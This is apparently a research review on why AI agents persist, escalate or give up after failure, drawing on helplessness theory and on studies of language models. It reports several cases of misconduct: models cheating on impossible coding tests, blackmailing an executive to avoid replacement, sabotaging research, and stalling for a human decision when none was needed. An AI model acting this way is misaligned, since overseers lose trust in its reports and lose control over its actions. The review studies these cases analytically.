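Roth and Kubal tested the idea of an early rise with students. They varied how important the task seemed and how much feedback the students received that was unrelated to their answers. A small amount of this feedback tended to improve later performance, and a large amount impaired it in students who thought the task important. Seligman and Maier had seen something similar in their second experiment, where the dogs that pressed hardest on panels that did nothing were those that had learned to escape.

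The table lists each account's predictions. The last row goes somewhat beyond the 2016 theory, which is about prolonged adversity rather than failures as such.

| Account | After one failure | After several | After many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned helplessness (1967) | Keeps trying | Tries less as it learns that acting makes no difference | Stops, even in new situations where trying would work |
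| Explanations of failure (1978) | Little change if the cause seems temporary | Tries less if the cause seems lasting | Stops, and stops elsewhere too if the cause seems general |
| Wortman and Brehm (1975) | Tries harder if it expected control | Tries harder until convinced that control is lost | Stops |
| Klinger (1975) | Tries harder | Becomes aggressive | Withdraws, then recovers and turns to other goals |
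| Default passivity (2016) | Reacts actively | Becomes passive unless it has learned that it has control | Stays passive unless it has learned that it has control |

None of these accounts specifies how many failures count as "several". Unless an experimenter fixes the number beforehand, a defender can therefore explain any persistence by calling it early and any giving up by calling it late. The accounts disagree most clearly about the first few failures. Only Klinger's account and that of Wortman and Brehm predict that effort will rise above what it would have been without any failure.

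No single row of the table fits all the vending-machine agents. After the same mistake, Claude 3.5 Haiku persisted for more than a hundred simulated days, while Sonnet gave up almost at once. To explain this, a theory that counts failures would need another difference between the agents, such as how much control each expected to have.

### Twin copies of one model

One advantage of using language models instead of dogs in a yoked experiment is that the experimenter can copy the subject. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model, on a text game in which they gave two answers in a row, each either A or B. Schulz had already taught the model to answer B and then A before copying it. One copy then received a reward 90% of the time when it gave that sequence and 10% of the time otherwise. Its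 yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both received a small penalty for answering B first, which stood for the effort of pressing a panel.

Each copy played 512 times, and training adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, after every eight plays. Across eight pairs, the copies with control kept answering B and then A, in 4,039 of 4,096 plays. The yoked copies did so in only 634, and in 2,369 they answered A twice, which avoided the cost. Their answers could change only the cost, so avoiding it was the best they could do, even though it looks like what the dogs did when they stopped pressing.

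Schulz then kept only the weights and trained every copy on a new version of the game with different symbols, using each of the four possible answers in turn as the target. He measured how much each copy improved from its own starting point. The copies with control gained 4.02 points more of expected reward, after costs, than their yoked twins (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in all eight pairs. They learned faster, but both kinds of copy had reached about the same level after 16 rounds of training. On two of the four answers, the copies with control started behind their twins and overtook them within four rounds.

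The original theory of helplessness would attribute this gap to damage to the yoked copy. To check, Schulz added reference copies that had the training common to all copies but received no rewards in the game. Yoked copies learned about as fast as these, gaining 0.56 points more (interval −0.22 to 1.50), so any harm from lacking control was at most slight. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies, so their advantage came mostly from the benefit of having control.

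Part of that benefit may have come from practice, because the copies with control had repeated one answer throughout the game. When Schulz trained more copies on the same answers without the rewards that had followed each play, they showed most of the benefit, gaining 3.35 points over the reference copies.

His second experiment removed this difference. In each of 16 pairs, both twins trained on the same answers, which he had written in advance, and received the same number of rewards. One twin's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's came on plays chosen without regard to the answer. On a new task with three symbols and three answers in a row, the first twin's chance of giving the whole correct sequence rose by 8.67 points more than the second twin's (interval 7.71 to 9.45), again in every pair. The first twin started the new task 2.92 points ahead. The measure subtracts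 this lead, but the higher start may still have helped that twin improve faster.

Schulz connects these findings with the 2016 reversal, which also attributes the difference to what the subject with control learns, but the resemblance is loose. In 1967, dogs with control did no better than untreated dogs, and yoked dogs did much worse. In Schulz's experiment, copies with control did better than the reference copies, and yoked copies did no worse than them. He treats the gain as a second effect of control, separate from the effect in the dogs, which depended on a stress response the copies lack.

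The yoked copies also weren't failing. They couldn't influence their rewards, which came from twins that nearly always gave the right answer, so they were rewarded on roughly 89% of plays in the first experiment. They couldn't give up either, because they had to answer every time. The experiment therefore shows that control over rewards affects how a model learns, but not what repeated failure does to it.

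The experiments were also small. Schulz trained part of the weights of two Qwen3 models, the larger with about 1.7 billion parameters, on button games whose rewarded rule the models already knew. He leaves open whether the benefit requires rewards that depend on the answers, or whether any training that pushes the answers steadily in one direction would produce it.

### Failure in the weights and failure in the context

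Schulz erased everything a copy could have read about its own past, so only its weights could carry the effect. By contrast, when an agent fails forty times in one run, its weights normally stay the same and only its context changes, so it can adapt to its errors but doesn't learn in Schulz's sense.

Schulz and Scheuber propose telling the two apart by starting a fresh conversation with nothing carried over. If the state disappears, it was in the context, and if it remains, it is in the weights. By this test, a dog that still would not jump a week later was in a lasting state of passivity. But an agent that abandoned a project yesterday should start today's run with no trace of that, unless someone has trained it further in between.

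Many harnesses weaken this distinction by letting agents keep notes. Schulz and Scheuber treat such notes as text that the agent reads, so a conversation that begins by loading them is not a fresh start. An agent that writes "this approach does not work" in its notes can pass its discouragement on to every later run, though deleting that line would remove it.

It also matters how the state arose. A story about a desperate person describes a state to the model, while failing tool calls expose it to the consequences of its own actions. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them. Some simpler programs, which learn by trial and error and have never been trained on text, have become "helpless" after punishment they could not escape. But none of the audited studies that described a language model's state in psychiatric terms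 had produced that state through consequences alone.

### Do agents give up within a run?

No published experiment appears to have varied how much control an agent has during a run and then measured whether it stops trying. The closest studies had other aims, and their results differ. In the rejection experiment on Gemma 3 27B, the model could quit, but rejection mainly led it to open the forbidden answer key. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that in small models, a record of a failed tool call makes the model more likely to write the same call again, which is close to the opposite of helplessness.

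*Hell or High Water* (2025) tested agents on tasks in which some of their tools stopped working. Agents could read in the error message that a tool had stopped working and that they should try another, but they could not reliably find a backup plan. Larger open-weight models did much better than smaller ones, which suggests that many of the failures reflected limited ability. An agent that cannot think of an alternative will stop or repeat itself even if it is willing to continue. The models tested predate most of those now in use.

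*OptionWorld* (2026) examines language models as long-term personal assistants and separates finding information from acting on it. The best of six systems completed 61.6% of its targets. In about half of all failures (1,038 of 2,096), the agent had obtained all the main facts it needed before the deadline but still did not finish. Giving up could explain many of these failures, but so could plain mistakes. In one comparison, Anthropic's Fable followed up on an unanswered authorization request and completed the task, while Alibaba's Qwen stalled after its requests were rejected. But silence and refusal are different obstacles, and a sensible person might also follow up on an unanswered request and accept a refusal.

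The most direct count comes from *Memphis* (2026), which turned a real attempt by a model called Seb into a simulated task and tested whether other agents failed as Seb had. The researchers labeled the shortcomings in 15 runs by a Sol model from OpenAI and 15 by Anthropic's Opus, then had one instance of each model label them again without seeing the names of the runs. Giving up a search was the most common failure in every set of labels except the researchers' own for Sol, where unsuitable equipment stands were more common. The two blind raters agreed on 107 of 120 labels, but both found more failures than the researchers did.

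Giving up a search is therefore common in at least one task with recent models. It's unclear whether earlier failure caused it, since nobody compared these runs with runs in which the early searches had succeeded. Sol also stopped looking for lights in the same scenario in all three rounds of testing. Something about that scenario seems to have triggered the stop, perhaps how scarce the lights were or how the search results looked, but counting the failures can't show what it was.

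### Observation and metaphor

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which teams of agents propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. The researchers ran it for three months on projects in more than ten scientific fields, and they list "premature abandonment" and "learned helplessness" among the system's failures.

Sun and colleagues describe three ways an AI system gives up, and attribute all of them to a lack of motivation. In the first, an experiment gives a negative result and the system concludes that the idea is infeasible. They compare this unfavourably with a domestic cat that tries to open a locked food container for twenty days running. In the second, the system stops and announces that it is waiting for a human decision when none is needed, which wastes a night of computing time. The third is a disguised form of giving up, in which the system declares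 a project ready for writing before the key experiments are finished.

These are useful observations from people who watched the system closely, but Sun and colleagues give no counts for them and no comparison with projects that began well. They are also inconsistent about the first failure, premature abandonment. Their inventory lists it as visible to the system and repairable by adding a loop of agents that check each other, but later in the paper they put it among the failures that no agent can notice and no available mechanism can fix.

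Another possible explanation, besides motivation, is that the agent underestimates how often sound ideas fail at first. Sun and colleagues say that first experiments almost never work, usually because of a bug, and that the system does not know this. Suppose that an idea has an even chance of being sound, that a sound idea still fails its first experiment nine times in ten, and that an unsound one always fails. After one failure, the chance that the idea is sound falls only from 50% to about 47%. An agent that believed sound ideas failed their first experiment just one time in ten would put the chance at 9% and sensibly drop the idea. Correcting that belief would fix the mistake without making the agent more persistent by character.

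The "learned helplessness" may have an even simpler source. In Sun and colleagues' design, the scheduling agent asks the user for help when another agent repeatedly fails. A system that stops after repeated failures and waits for a person is doing nearly the same thing. It may have applied the rule too readily, but the rule would make it stop whether or not the earlier failures had changed its expectations. Later agents also read the system's files on the state of each experiment and the lessons learned from it, so discouragement could pass between agents as text.

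Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, uses the term more loosely. In one 86-turn conversation, a model readily analysed other companies but repeatedly said it could not evaluate its own developer. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" and attributes it to training that rewards a model for avoiding sensitive topics. He presents the term as a metaphor and makes no claim about the model's internal workings or about other models.

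The metaphor leaves out the central feature of the dog experiments, which is that the yoked dogs became passive because nothing they did affected the shocks. A model trained to avoid a topic is more like the dogs whose panel worked, because its rewards depended closely on what it said. Lee's model also hadn't failed at anything before it refused. If the training worked as he describes, the model learned to refuse because refusing was rewarded.

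Seligman and Maier's design could easily be adapted to a single run. One agent would work with a faulty tool whose errors it could clear by changing its request. A second, yoked agent would get the same errors at the same steps, whatever it requested. A third would start with an equally long record of unrelated work. All three would then get a new task in the same context, with working tools and the option of stopping, and the experimenter would count their attempts. Learned helplessness predicts that the yoked agent would stop first. Wortman and Brehm's account predicts that it would make more attempts than the third agent if it had met two or three errors, and fewer if it had met forty. Giving each agent the new task again in a fresh conversation, without its notes, would show whether any effect lasted beyond the original context.

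## Do failing agents imitate human reactions from their training text?

A failing agent might persist, make threats or give up because it learned to write by predicting text in which people do these things. It may just be continuing a familiar kind of story, an explanation that is not part of any of the human theories. There is good evidence that agents draw on human writing for such reactions, but much less about how often an agent failing at a real task is acting out a story.

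### What the hypothesis claims

In pretraining, a model needs some grasp of what people say and do after repeated failure to predict, for example, how a novel continues when a character has failed the same exam three times. According to the imitation hypothesis, an agent uses the same knowledge when it fails. Its context is a record of failed attempts, which resembles a story about someone who keeps failing, and its next message would be a likely continuation of that story.

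Failing agents almost certainly imitate people in how they describe failure, since they learned the words from human text. A stronger hypothesis is that they also imitate human actions. If so, Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its vending-machine supplier with legal action because the character in that correspondence would have done so next.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. A chatbot's prompt describes a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character. The conversation then adds to the description and can override it. In Haiku's case, weeks of its own angry letters probably defined the character more than the original instructions did.

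Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compare this with a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object but never picks one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers, so if the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, when Haiku's supplier first seemed to be late, the text fitted both a calm shopkeeper who would check the storeroom again and a furious one, and each angry letter made the calm one less likely.

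An experimenter could test this by copying the context at several points in a failing run and generating a hundred continuations from each. The reactions should vary widely just after the first error and much less after twenty ultimatums.

Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and were unsure whether it would hold after later training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend it to finished assistants. They think pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They don't think developers train models to sound distressed, and some of the distress interferes with the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. They think the model most likely expresses emotion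 because it predicts that a human in the Assistant's position would.

Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Certain conversations, including emotional ones, push a model away from the Assistant end, and it then behaves less like an assistant. Repeated failure could lead to a breakdown this way, although an emotional conversation differs from a tool that keeps returning errors.

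### What the hypothesis predicts

Like the human theories, the imitation hypothesis can be made to fit almost any breakdown after the fact. But it does make some predictions that could turn out false:

- Base models should show these reactions when they continue a suitable beginning, since they have already learned from the text.
- Details that indicate what kind of story this is, such as the agent's role and what it stands to lose, should change the reaction even if the task stays the same.
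- Post-training should be able to make a reaction more or less common, because it changes which character the model plays.
- Changing how the training text portrays characters in trouble should change how the model behaves in trouble.

The second of these is the hardest to check with existing studies. In one escalation experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive whose backstory included a divorce and stock options. The role and the stakes seem to have influenced its behavior, but the experiment had no control group. Effects that appear only when a prompt names a famous experiment are better evidence, though they concern conformity more than failure.

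### Rejection before and after post-training

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested nine models from seven families by repeatedly rejecting their answers. The tasks included number puzzles with no solution, factual questions and ordinary user requests, and conversations lasted three to eight turns. They collected 4,000 responses from each model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning incoherent breakdown. A second model rescored 260 of the responses, and 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude Sonnet 4's.

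On the eight-turn puzzles, the average score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of these conversations reached at least 5, which is strong negative emotion on the scale. Less than 1% of conversations with models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did.

These models were trained on broadly similar text, so the text alone can't explain why Google's models showed distress and the others stayed calm. Soligo and colleagues therefore compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families: Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Base models aren't trained to answer chat messages, so they gave every model the opening of an answer and let it write the rest.

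The researchers took the openings from 20 of Gemma's most frustrated answers. They cut each puzzle answer either 20 tokens in, when its tone was still neutral, or at the first emotional phrase. They cut answers to text questions only at the first emotional phrase. Claude then paraphrased the openings to remove Gemma's style. Each model wrote 50 continuations of every opening, and the judge scored only the new text.

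The three base models behaved much alike. Their average frustration scores on the puzzles never exceeded 1.5, and on the text questions they ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo. Post-training lowered frustration in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Gemma. After a neutral opening, Gemma's base model became highly frustrated in 2% of continuations and its post-trained version in 6%, while the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models never did.

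This fits the predictions about base models and post-training, but the evidence for the base-model prediction is thin. The base models' frustration was generally low, and it was highest after openings that were already emotional, which any good text predictor would continue in the same tone. A 2% rate after a neutral opening doesn't suggest a strong tendency to despair.

Gemma's outbursts seem to come largely from its post-training, but Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details and could not find out which part was responsible. Perhaps it rewarded contrite apologies, which would then pile up with each rejection. In that case the words would come from human text, but the habit of repeating them would come from the rewards. Further training on a few hundred examples nearly removed the outbursts, which also shows how much post-training matters.

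Soligo and colleagues cut extremely frustrated answers off shortly before the end and had models continue them. No model consistently recovered, whether or not it had been through post-training. This fits Shanahan's account if each despairing line rules out more of the calm characters the model could play. But a model that repeats the style of recent text would do the same, and the researchers say they can't tell from their evidence whether the cause is internal states, role-play or learned patterns of wording.

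### Emotion concepts inside Claude

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They fed the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity and extracted a pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

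The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level, changing nothing else, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

Anthropic concludes that the model inherited these emotion vectors from pretraining and that post-training changed how strongly they activate. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training increased the activation of "gloomy" and "reflective" and decreased that of stronger emotions such as "exasperated". Anthropic's explanation resembles the imitation hypothesis. Angry customers write differently from satisfied ones, so representing anger helps a model predict their messages. Developers can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it knows about people.

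The most relevant test for failing agents used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Activation of the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the cheating solution passed the tests. The model cheated more when steered towards desperation and less when steered towards calm. Some of the cheating under desperation came with composed, methodical reasoning and no emotional language, so a calm tone does not rule out such cheating.

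The researchers also tested steering on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company scenario, where the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critical review of the study, pushing the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, and pushing the opposite way reduced it to zero. A moderate push towards anger also increased blackmail, but under a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail.

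That last detail about anger matches hostile aggression more closely than anything in the rejection experiments on Gemma, since the model did harm at the expense of its own goal. But because the researchers induced the anger, the result shows how a concept of anger affects the model's behavior without showing that being blocked makes the model angry.

The findings on desperation fit the imitation explanation well. Anthropic derived the desperation vector from stories about fictional characters. In the blackmail scenario, the vector was active when Claude read the executive's desperate emails and again when Claude wrote its own reply. The model seems to use the same representation for other characters and for the one it plays. Anthropic also found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text being written, not a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's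 emotions and may return to Claude's own situation afterwards.

This doesn't show that the agent itself is desperate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that steering can't show that, because a concept that a model uses to predict text will influence the text it writes. On this view, evidence of emotion in the agent itself would have to track the agent's own history and circumstances in a way that human emotion concepts don't fully explain. The rise after each failed attempt does track the agent's history, but a novelist would write a programmer running out of ideas the same way, so the rise can't settle the question.

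The link between desperation and cheating also doesn't hold everywhere. When researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards desperation, they found no increase in misbehaviour, although the steering was weak. The two studies used different models and tasks, and either could explain the different results.

### A failing person or a rogue machine?

A failing agent could copy at least two kinds of character from its training text. One is a person in difficulty, who apologizes, blames someone or gives up. Another is the fictional AI that turns on people when they try to stop it. Shanahan and colleagues cite *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* as sources for this character, and warn that real AI systems might come to behave like it.

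Gemma's outbursts clearly resemble a person's. One includes a question about why its brain is struggling, though Gemma has no brain. Haiku's letters likewise read like those of a small-business owner who thinks a supplier has cheated him. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer is harder to classify. Its post resembled the many quarrels between programmers online, but the complaint was about prejudice against AI.

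The other character appears when the text calls for it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about not revealing its "secret goal", and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories and essays about AI takeover. A developer's rewards are very unlikely to have taught it this goal.

The character a model plays seems to affect what it does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Sabotage was already fairly common when the prompt called the AI Claude, and it became considerably more common when they replaced that name with randomly chosen ones. They think the model reads such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in its training text, while the name Claude brings back some of the character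 it learned in post-training.

This is the cleanest evidence that a cue about role matters, because the name changes nothing about the task or its rewards. But it concerns sabotage, not failure. An agent whose supplier is late has no obvious reason to think it is in a film about killer robots unless its prompt or its own earlier messages have suggested it. An agent that blackmails someone to avoid replacement may therefore be imitating a quite different character from one that despairs over an unsolved puzzle, and a remedy for one behavior might not affect the other.

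### Experiments that change the training text

If the training text is the cause, then changing it should change the behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. They varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got text with most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human characters filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

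The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether the successor will be loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Some scenarios came from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios but none from the textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

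| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to situations the documents did not cover, while the effect of bad examples was small and did not carry over. After the same post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which a simple theory of copying would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

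The models were small and chose between two written options. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance, and they did not use the kind of reinforcement learning now used to train leading models.

Kutasov and colleagues did a similar experiment on a much more capable model. They trained an Anthropic base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, then on a general set of chats. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. In scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, it did so significantly less than a model trained without the stories. A larger set of documents, which combined stories with descriptions of the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, but it isn't clear how much of that drop the stories caused.

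Together these experiments are fairly strong evidence that text about AI shapes how a model behaves when it plays an AI. They are much weaker evidence about how agents react to failure, because neither team changed how the text portrays people or machines whose plans keep going wrong, and neither measured persistence, angry letters or giving up.

Someone could do this without pretraining a new model. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, models given the examples late chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout. An experimenter could train one copy of an existing base model on stories about people who fail repeatedly and stay sensible, a second on the same stories with an AI as the main character, and a third on unrelated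 stories. After the same post-training, all three would face the repeated rejections that upset Gemma. If only the AI stories helped, the model would seem to be imitating AI characters specifically, and if both sets helped, it would seem to draw on characters in general.

### Imitation or a reaction that paid off?

The main rival explanation is reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to make rewarded actions more likely. A coding model that is rewarded whenever the tests pass could learn to respond to several failed honest attempts by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. It could learn this without examples of people doing so in its training text, and without anything resembling desperation.

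A reaction is more likely to be imitation if it would never have earned a reward in training. Cheating on tests would have earned one, but reporting a $2 fee to the FBI would not. Marks and colleagues use roughly this argument to conclude that Gemini's distress comes from imitation. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since rewards can accidentally encourage useless habits. Human raters may prefer apologetic answers, for example, and a model that learned to try again because it often worked in training might keep doing so when there is no chance of success.

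The stage of training at which a reaction appears is better evidence of its source. An experimenter with access to a model's intermediate versions could give each the same failing context. A reaction probably comes from the training text if the base model already shows it and reinforcement learning doesn't change it, but probably not if it appears only during reinforcement learning. A rise in frustration like Gemma's could come from both, since the base model already shows some and later training increases it.

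Kutasov and colleagues had access to such versions of Claude and considered three explanations for its blackmail. Training meant to improve its behaviour might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, rewards for other tasks might have produced it as a side effect, or training might have left a gap that the model filled from pretraining. They favour the third explanation. Misbehaviour in their scenarios fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the extra stories, whereas it would be expected to rise if rewards were the source. Almost all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so it had little to guide it when it acted as an agent.

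That is a good argument about blackmail, though it comes from a company studying its own model. It doesn't apply to cheating on impossible tasks, where the rewards are an obvious reason for the behavior.

To separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, a researcher would have to vary both. They could train one copy of a base model on stories in which people stay calm under pressure and another on stories in which people break down. They would then duplicate each model, rewarding one version on tasks where honest persistence eventually works and the other on tasks where only a shortcut does. If the four models' reactions to failure depend mainly on the stories, imitation is the better explanation, and if they depend mainly on the rewards, reinforcement learning is. My guess is that the text supplies the possible reactions and the rewards make some of them more common.

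Some reactions of this kind can occur without imitation. The simple trial-and-error programs that became passive after inescapable punishment can't have copied their passivity from anyone.

The balance may also change as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling it up will give models more chances to learn behaviour that doesn't come from any character in the training text. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they based that judgement on experience rather than measurement.

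Marks and colleagues note that the training text of later AI systems now includes information about earlier ones. Haiku's letters are public, as are many other records of agents breaking down, so a future model may be trained on accounts of failing agents as well as failing people. If it breaks down in the same way, it could be imitating an earlier model that was imitating people.

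## Can an agent get stuck or escalate without anything like human motives?

An agent can get stuck, break rules or press on with a mistake without reacting to failure as a person would or playing a character who does. The model may copy its own failed actions because they are in its context. Its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks by any method. Or it may reason sensibly from a mistaken picture of its situation. In the record of a run, any of these can look like stubbornness or desperation.

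### Copying a call that has just failed

After a failed tool call, most harnesses leave the exact text of the call in the context, followed by an error message. Developers expect the message to make the model less likely to repeat the call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan tested whether it does on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

Most of the tests took place in a simulated office, where an agent uses twelve tools to manage such things as files, calendars and messages. Gumaan froze each task at a point where the agent was about to act and picked a call that would fail there, such as one that left out a required argument. The next step was to calculate how likely the model was to write that exact call, both before the attempt and after the harness had recorded the call and its error message. The corrective gain is the difference between the logarithms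 of these two probabilities:

corrective gain = log P(call before the attempt) − log P(call after the recorded failure)

The gain is positive if the record discourages the call and negative if it encourages it. It was negative for all six models.

The log-probability of the failed call rose by an average of 1.03 nats (natural-log units) per token, so each token became on average about 2.8 times (e^1.03) as likely as before. Tokens that were already nearly certain can't rise that much, so most of the increase must come from the unlikely parts of the call, such as a wrong argument name.

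These factors multiply over a whole call. The average change per call was −17.38 nats, a factor of about 35 million. The factor can be this large because any exact string of about 17 tokens starts out very unlikely. A call with a one in 100 million chance before the attempt would have about a one in three chance afterwards.

Gumaan also compared four possible calls for the same step: the one that had failed, the correct one and two other wrong ones. Counting only these four, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it, with a range of 0.25 to 0.88 across the six models. The 0.54 overstates how often an agent would repeat itself, because a model can also write something that is not among the four. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they produced an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases, up from none before the attempt.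 Nearly all of those cases came from three models in one family, SmolLM2, and two of the other models never repeated the call.

### The wording matters more than the failure

Recording a failed call adds both the call's wording and evidence of its failure to the context. To separate the effects of the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The copying term is the rise in the call's log-probability when the context contains the call and this neutral reply. The meaning term is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral reply. The two terms sum to the corrective gain with its sign reversed.

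In the simulated office, the copying term averaged 14.50 nats, or 83% of the total of 17.38. The meaning term was much smaller, and the error message made the failed call slightly more likely instead of less. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message usually names the tool and the argument again. Three of the models were also tested on repairing short Python programs. There the error message made them slightly less likely to repeat the failed code, but the copying term was far larger.

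Gumaan also told the models that the same call had succeeded. On average, this changed the call's log-probability by less than one nat compared with the error message, so a model was almost as likely to repeat the call after reading that it had worked as after reading that it had failed. This is hard to reconcile with any of the human theories, because frustration, helplessness and a wish to recover a loss all depend on the attempt having gone badly.

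Most of the increase in a failed call's likelihood depends on having that particular call in the context, rather than just any failure. Gumaan tested this by recording the failure of a different wrong call instead. The original call was then 13.71 nats less likely than when its own failure was in the context. The remaining increase may also be partly copying, because the two calls shared many tokens.

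Repeated failures strengthened the effect. In the two models given this test, a second failure of the same call added 3.33 nats to the rise, and a third added another 0.70. To an observer, the agent would seem to become more committed to a call each time it failed, much as escalation of commitment would predict, though most of the increase came with the second failure.

The loops also appeared when a model ran as an agent and made its own mistakes. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 42% of 24 office tasks, and 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same run. In one task, it had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer in a file. It converted the distance correctly, then wrote the same faulty file command five times, until it ran out of steps. Repetition was not its only problem, as 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness needed a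 tool call.

Researchers had already found parts of language models, called induction heads, that find an earlier place in the context resembling the current one and copy what came next. They help predict text because names, quotations and lines of code often recur within a document. Gumaan attributes the copying term to mechanisms like these but measured only the models' output probabilities, not their internal activity. If this explanation is right, the habit comes from pretraining but doesn't require the text to portray a person or any other character.

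The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as Gemma 3 27B, which is small compared with the leading models. Within each family, the larger model copied less. A line fitted through the six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but that point ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model is left out at a time, and Gumaan argues against relying on it. Histories that contain dead ends do slow some much larger agents, but those agents were following a wrong chain of documents, not repeating the exact same call. It is an open question whether this kind of copying still matters in the models that companies use for long tasks.

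### Retrying with the failures in view

Agents also retry whole tasks. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, built a mathematical model of an agent whose failed attempts stay in its context. In this model, an attempt consists of several steps and succeeds only if every step does. On the first attempt, each step has a small chance of going wrong. After any failed attempt, that chance is higher, because the context now contains errors. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p and each retry with a lower probability q, the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

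p + (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − q)^(K − 1)]

The first term covers success at the first attempt. The second covers a first failure followed by at least one successful retry.

Yang applied the formula to published results for Verdent, a coding agent tested on real software bugs. Verdent fixed 76.1% of them at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each retry had been as likely to succeed as a first attempt, three attempts would have fixed 98.6%. The 81.2% result implies that each retry succeeded only 11.3% of the time. Assuming eight steps per attempt, the chance of an error at each step rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on retries, a factor of seven.

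Yang calculated the two error rates from the two pass rates and an assumed number of steps, rather than measuring them. The almost perfect fit Yang reports was inevitable, because the model had one adjustable number, the success rate of a retry, and only one result to match. The fit also depends on Verdent having seen its earlier attempts when it retried. Yang infers this from a description of three consecutive attempts on the same issue, but the description doesn't state it.

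A simpler explanation is that some bugs are harder than others. Suppose Verdent can fix 81.2% of the bugs, with a 93.7% chance of success on each attempt, and can never fix the rest. It would then fix 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, exactly as observed, even if earlier failures did no harm. Yang's other examples support this explanation, because two agents that started afresh on every retry also fixed far fewer bugs than they would have if their attempts were independent. One fixed 49.5% within five attempts, against a predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes this gap to differences in difficulty, which could also explain all of Verdent's shortfall.

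Yang's model is still useful for showing how old failures would harm an agent. A modest rise in errors at each step can turn an agent that usually succeeds into one that usually fails, and an observer could easily say that it had become discouraged. But the model predicts that performance drops after one failure and then stays level, whereas learned helplessness predicts a gradual decline. Yang recommends clearing the context before each retry, although Gumaan found that this can make exact repetition worse in a small model.

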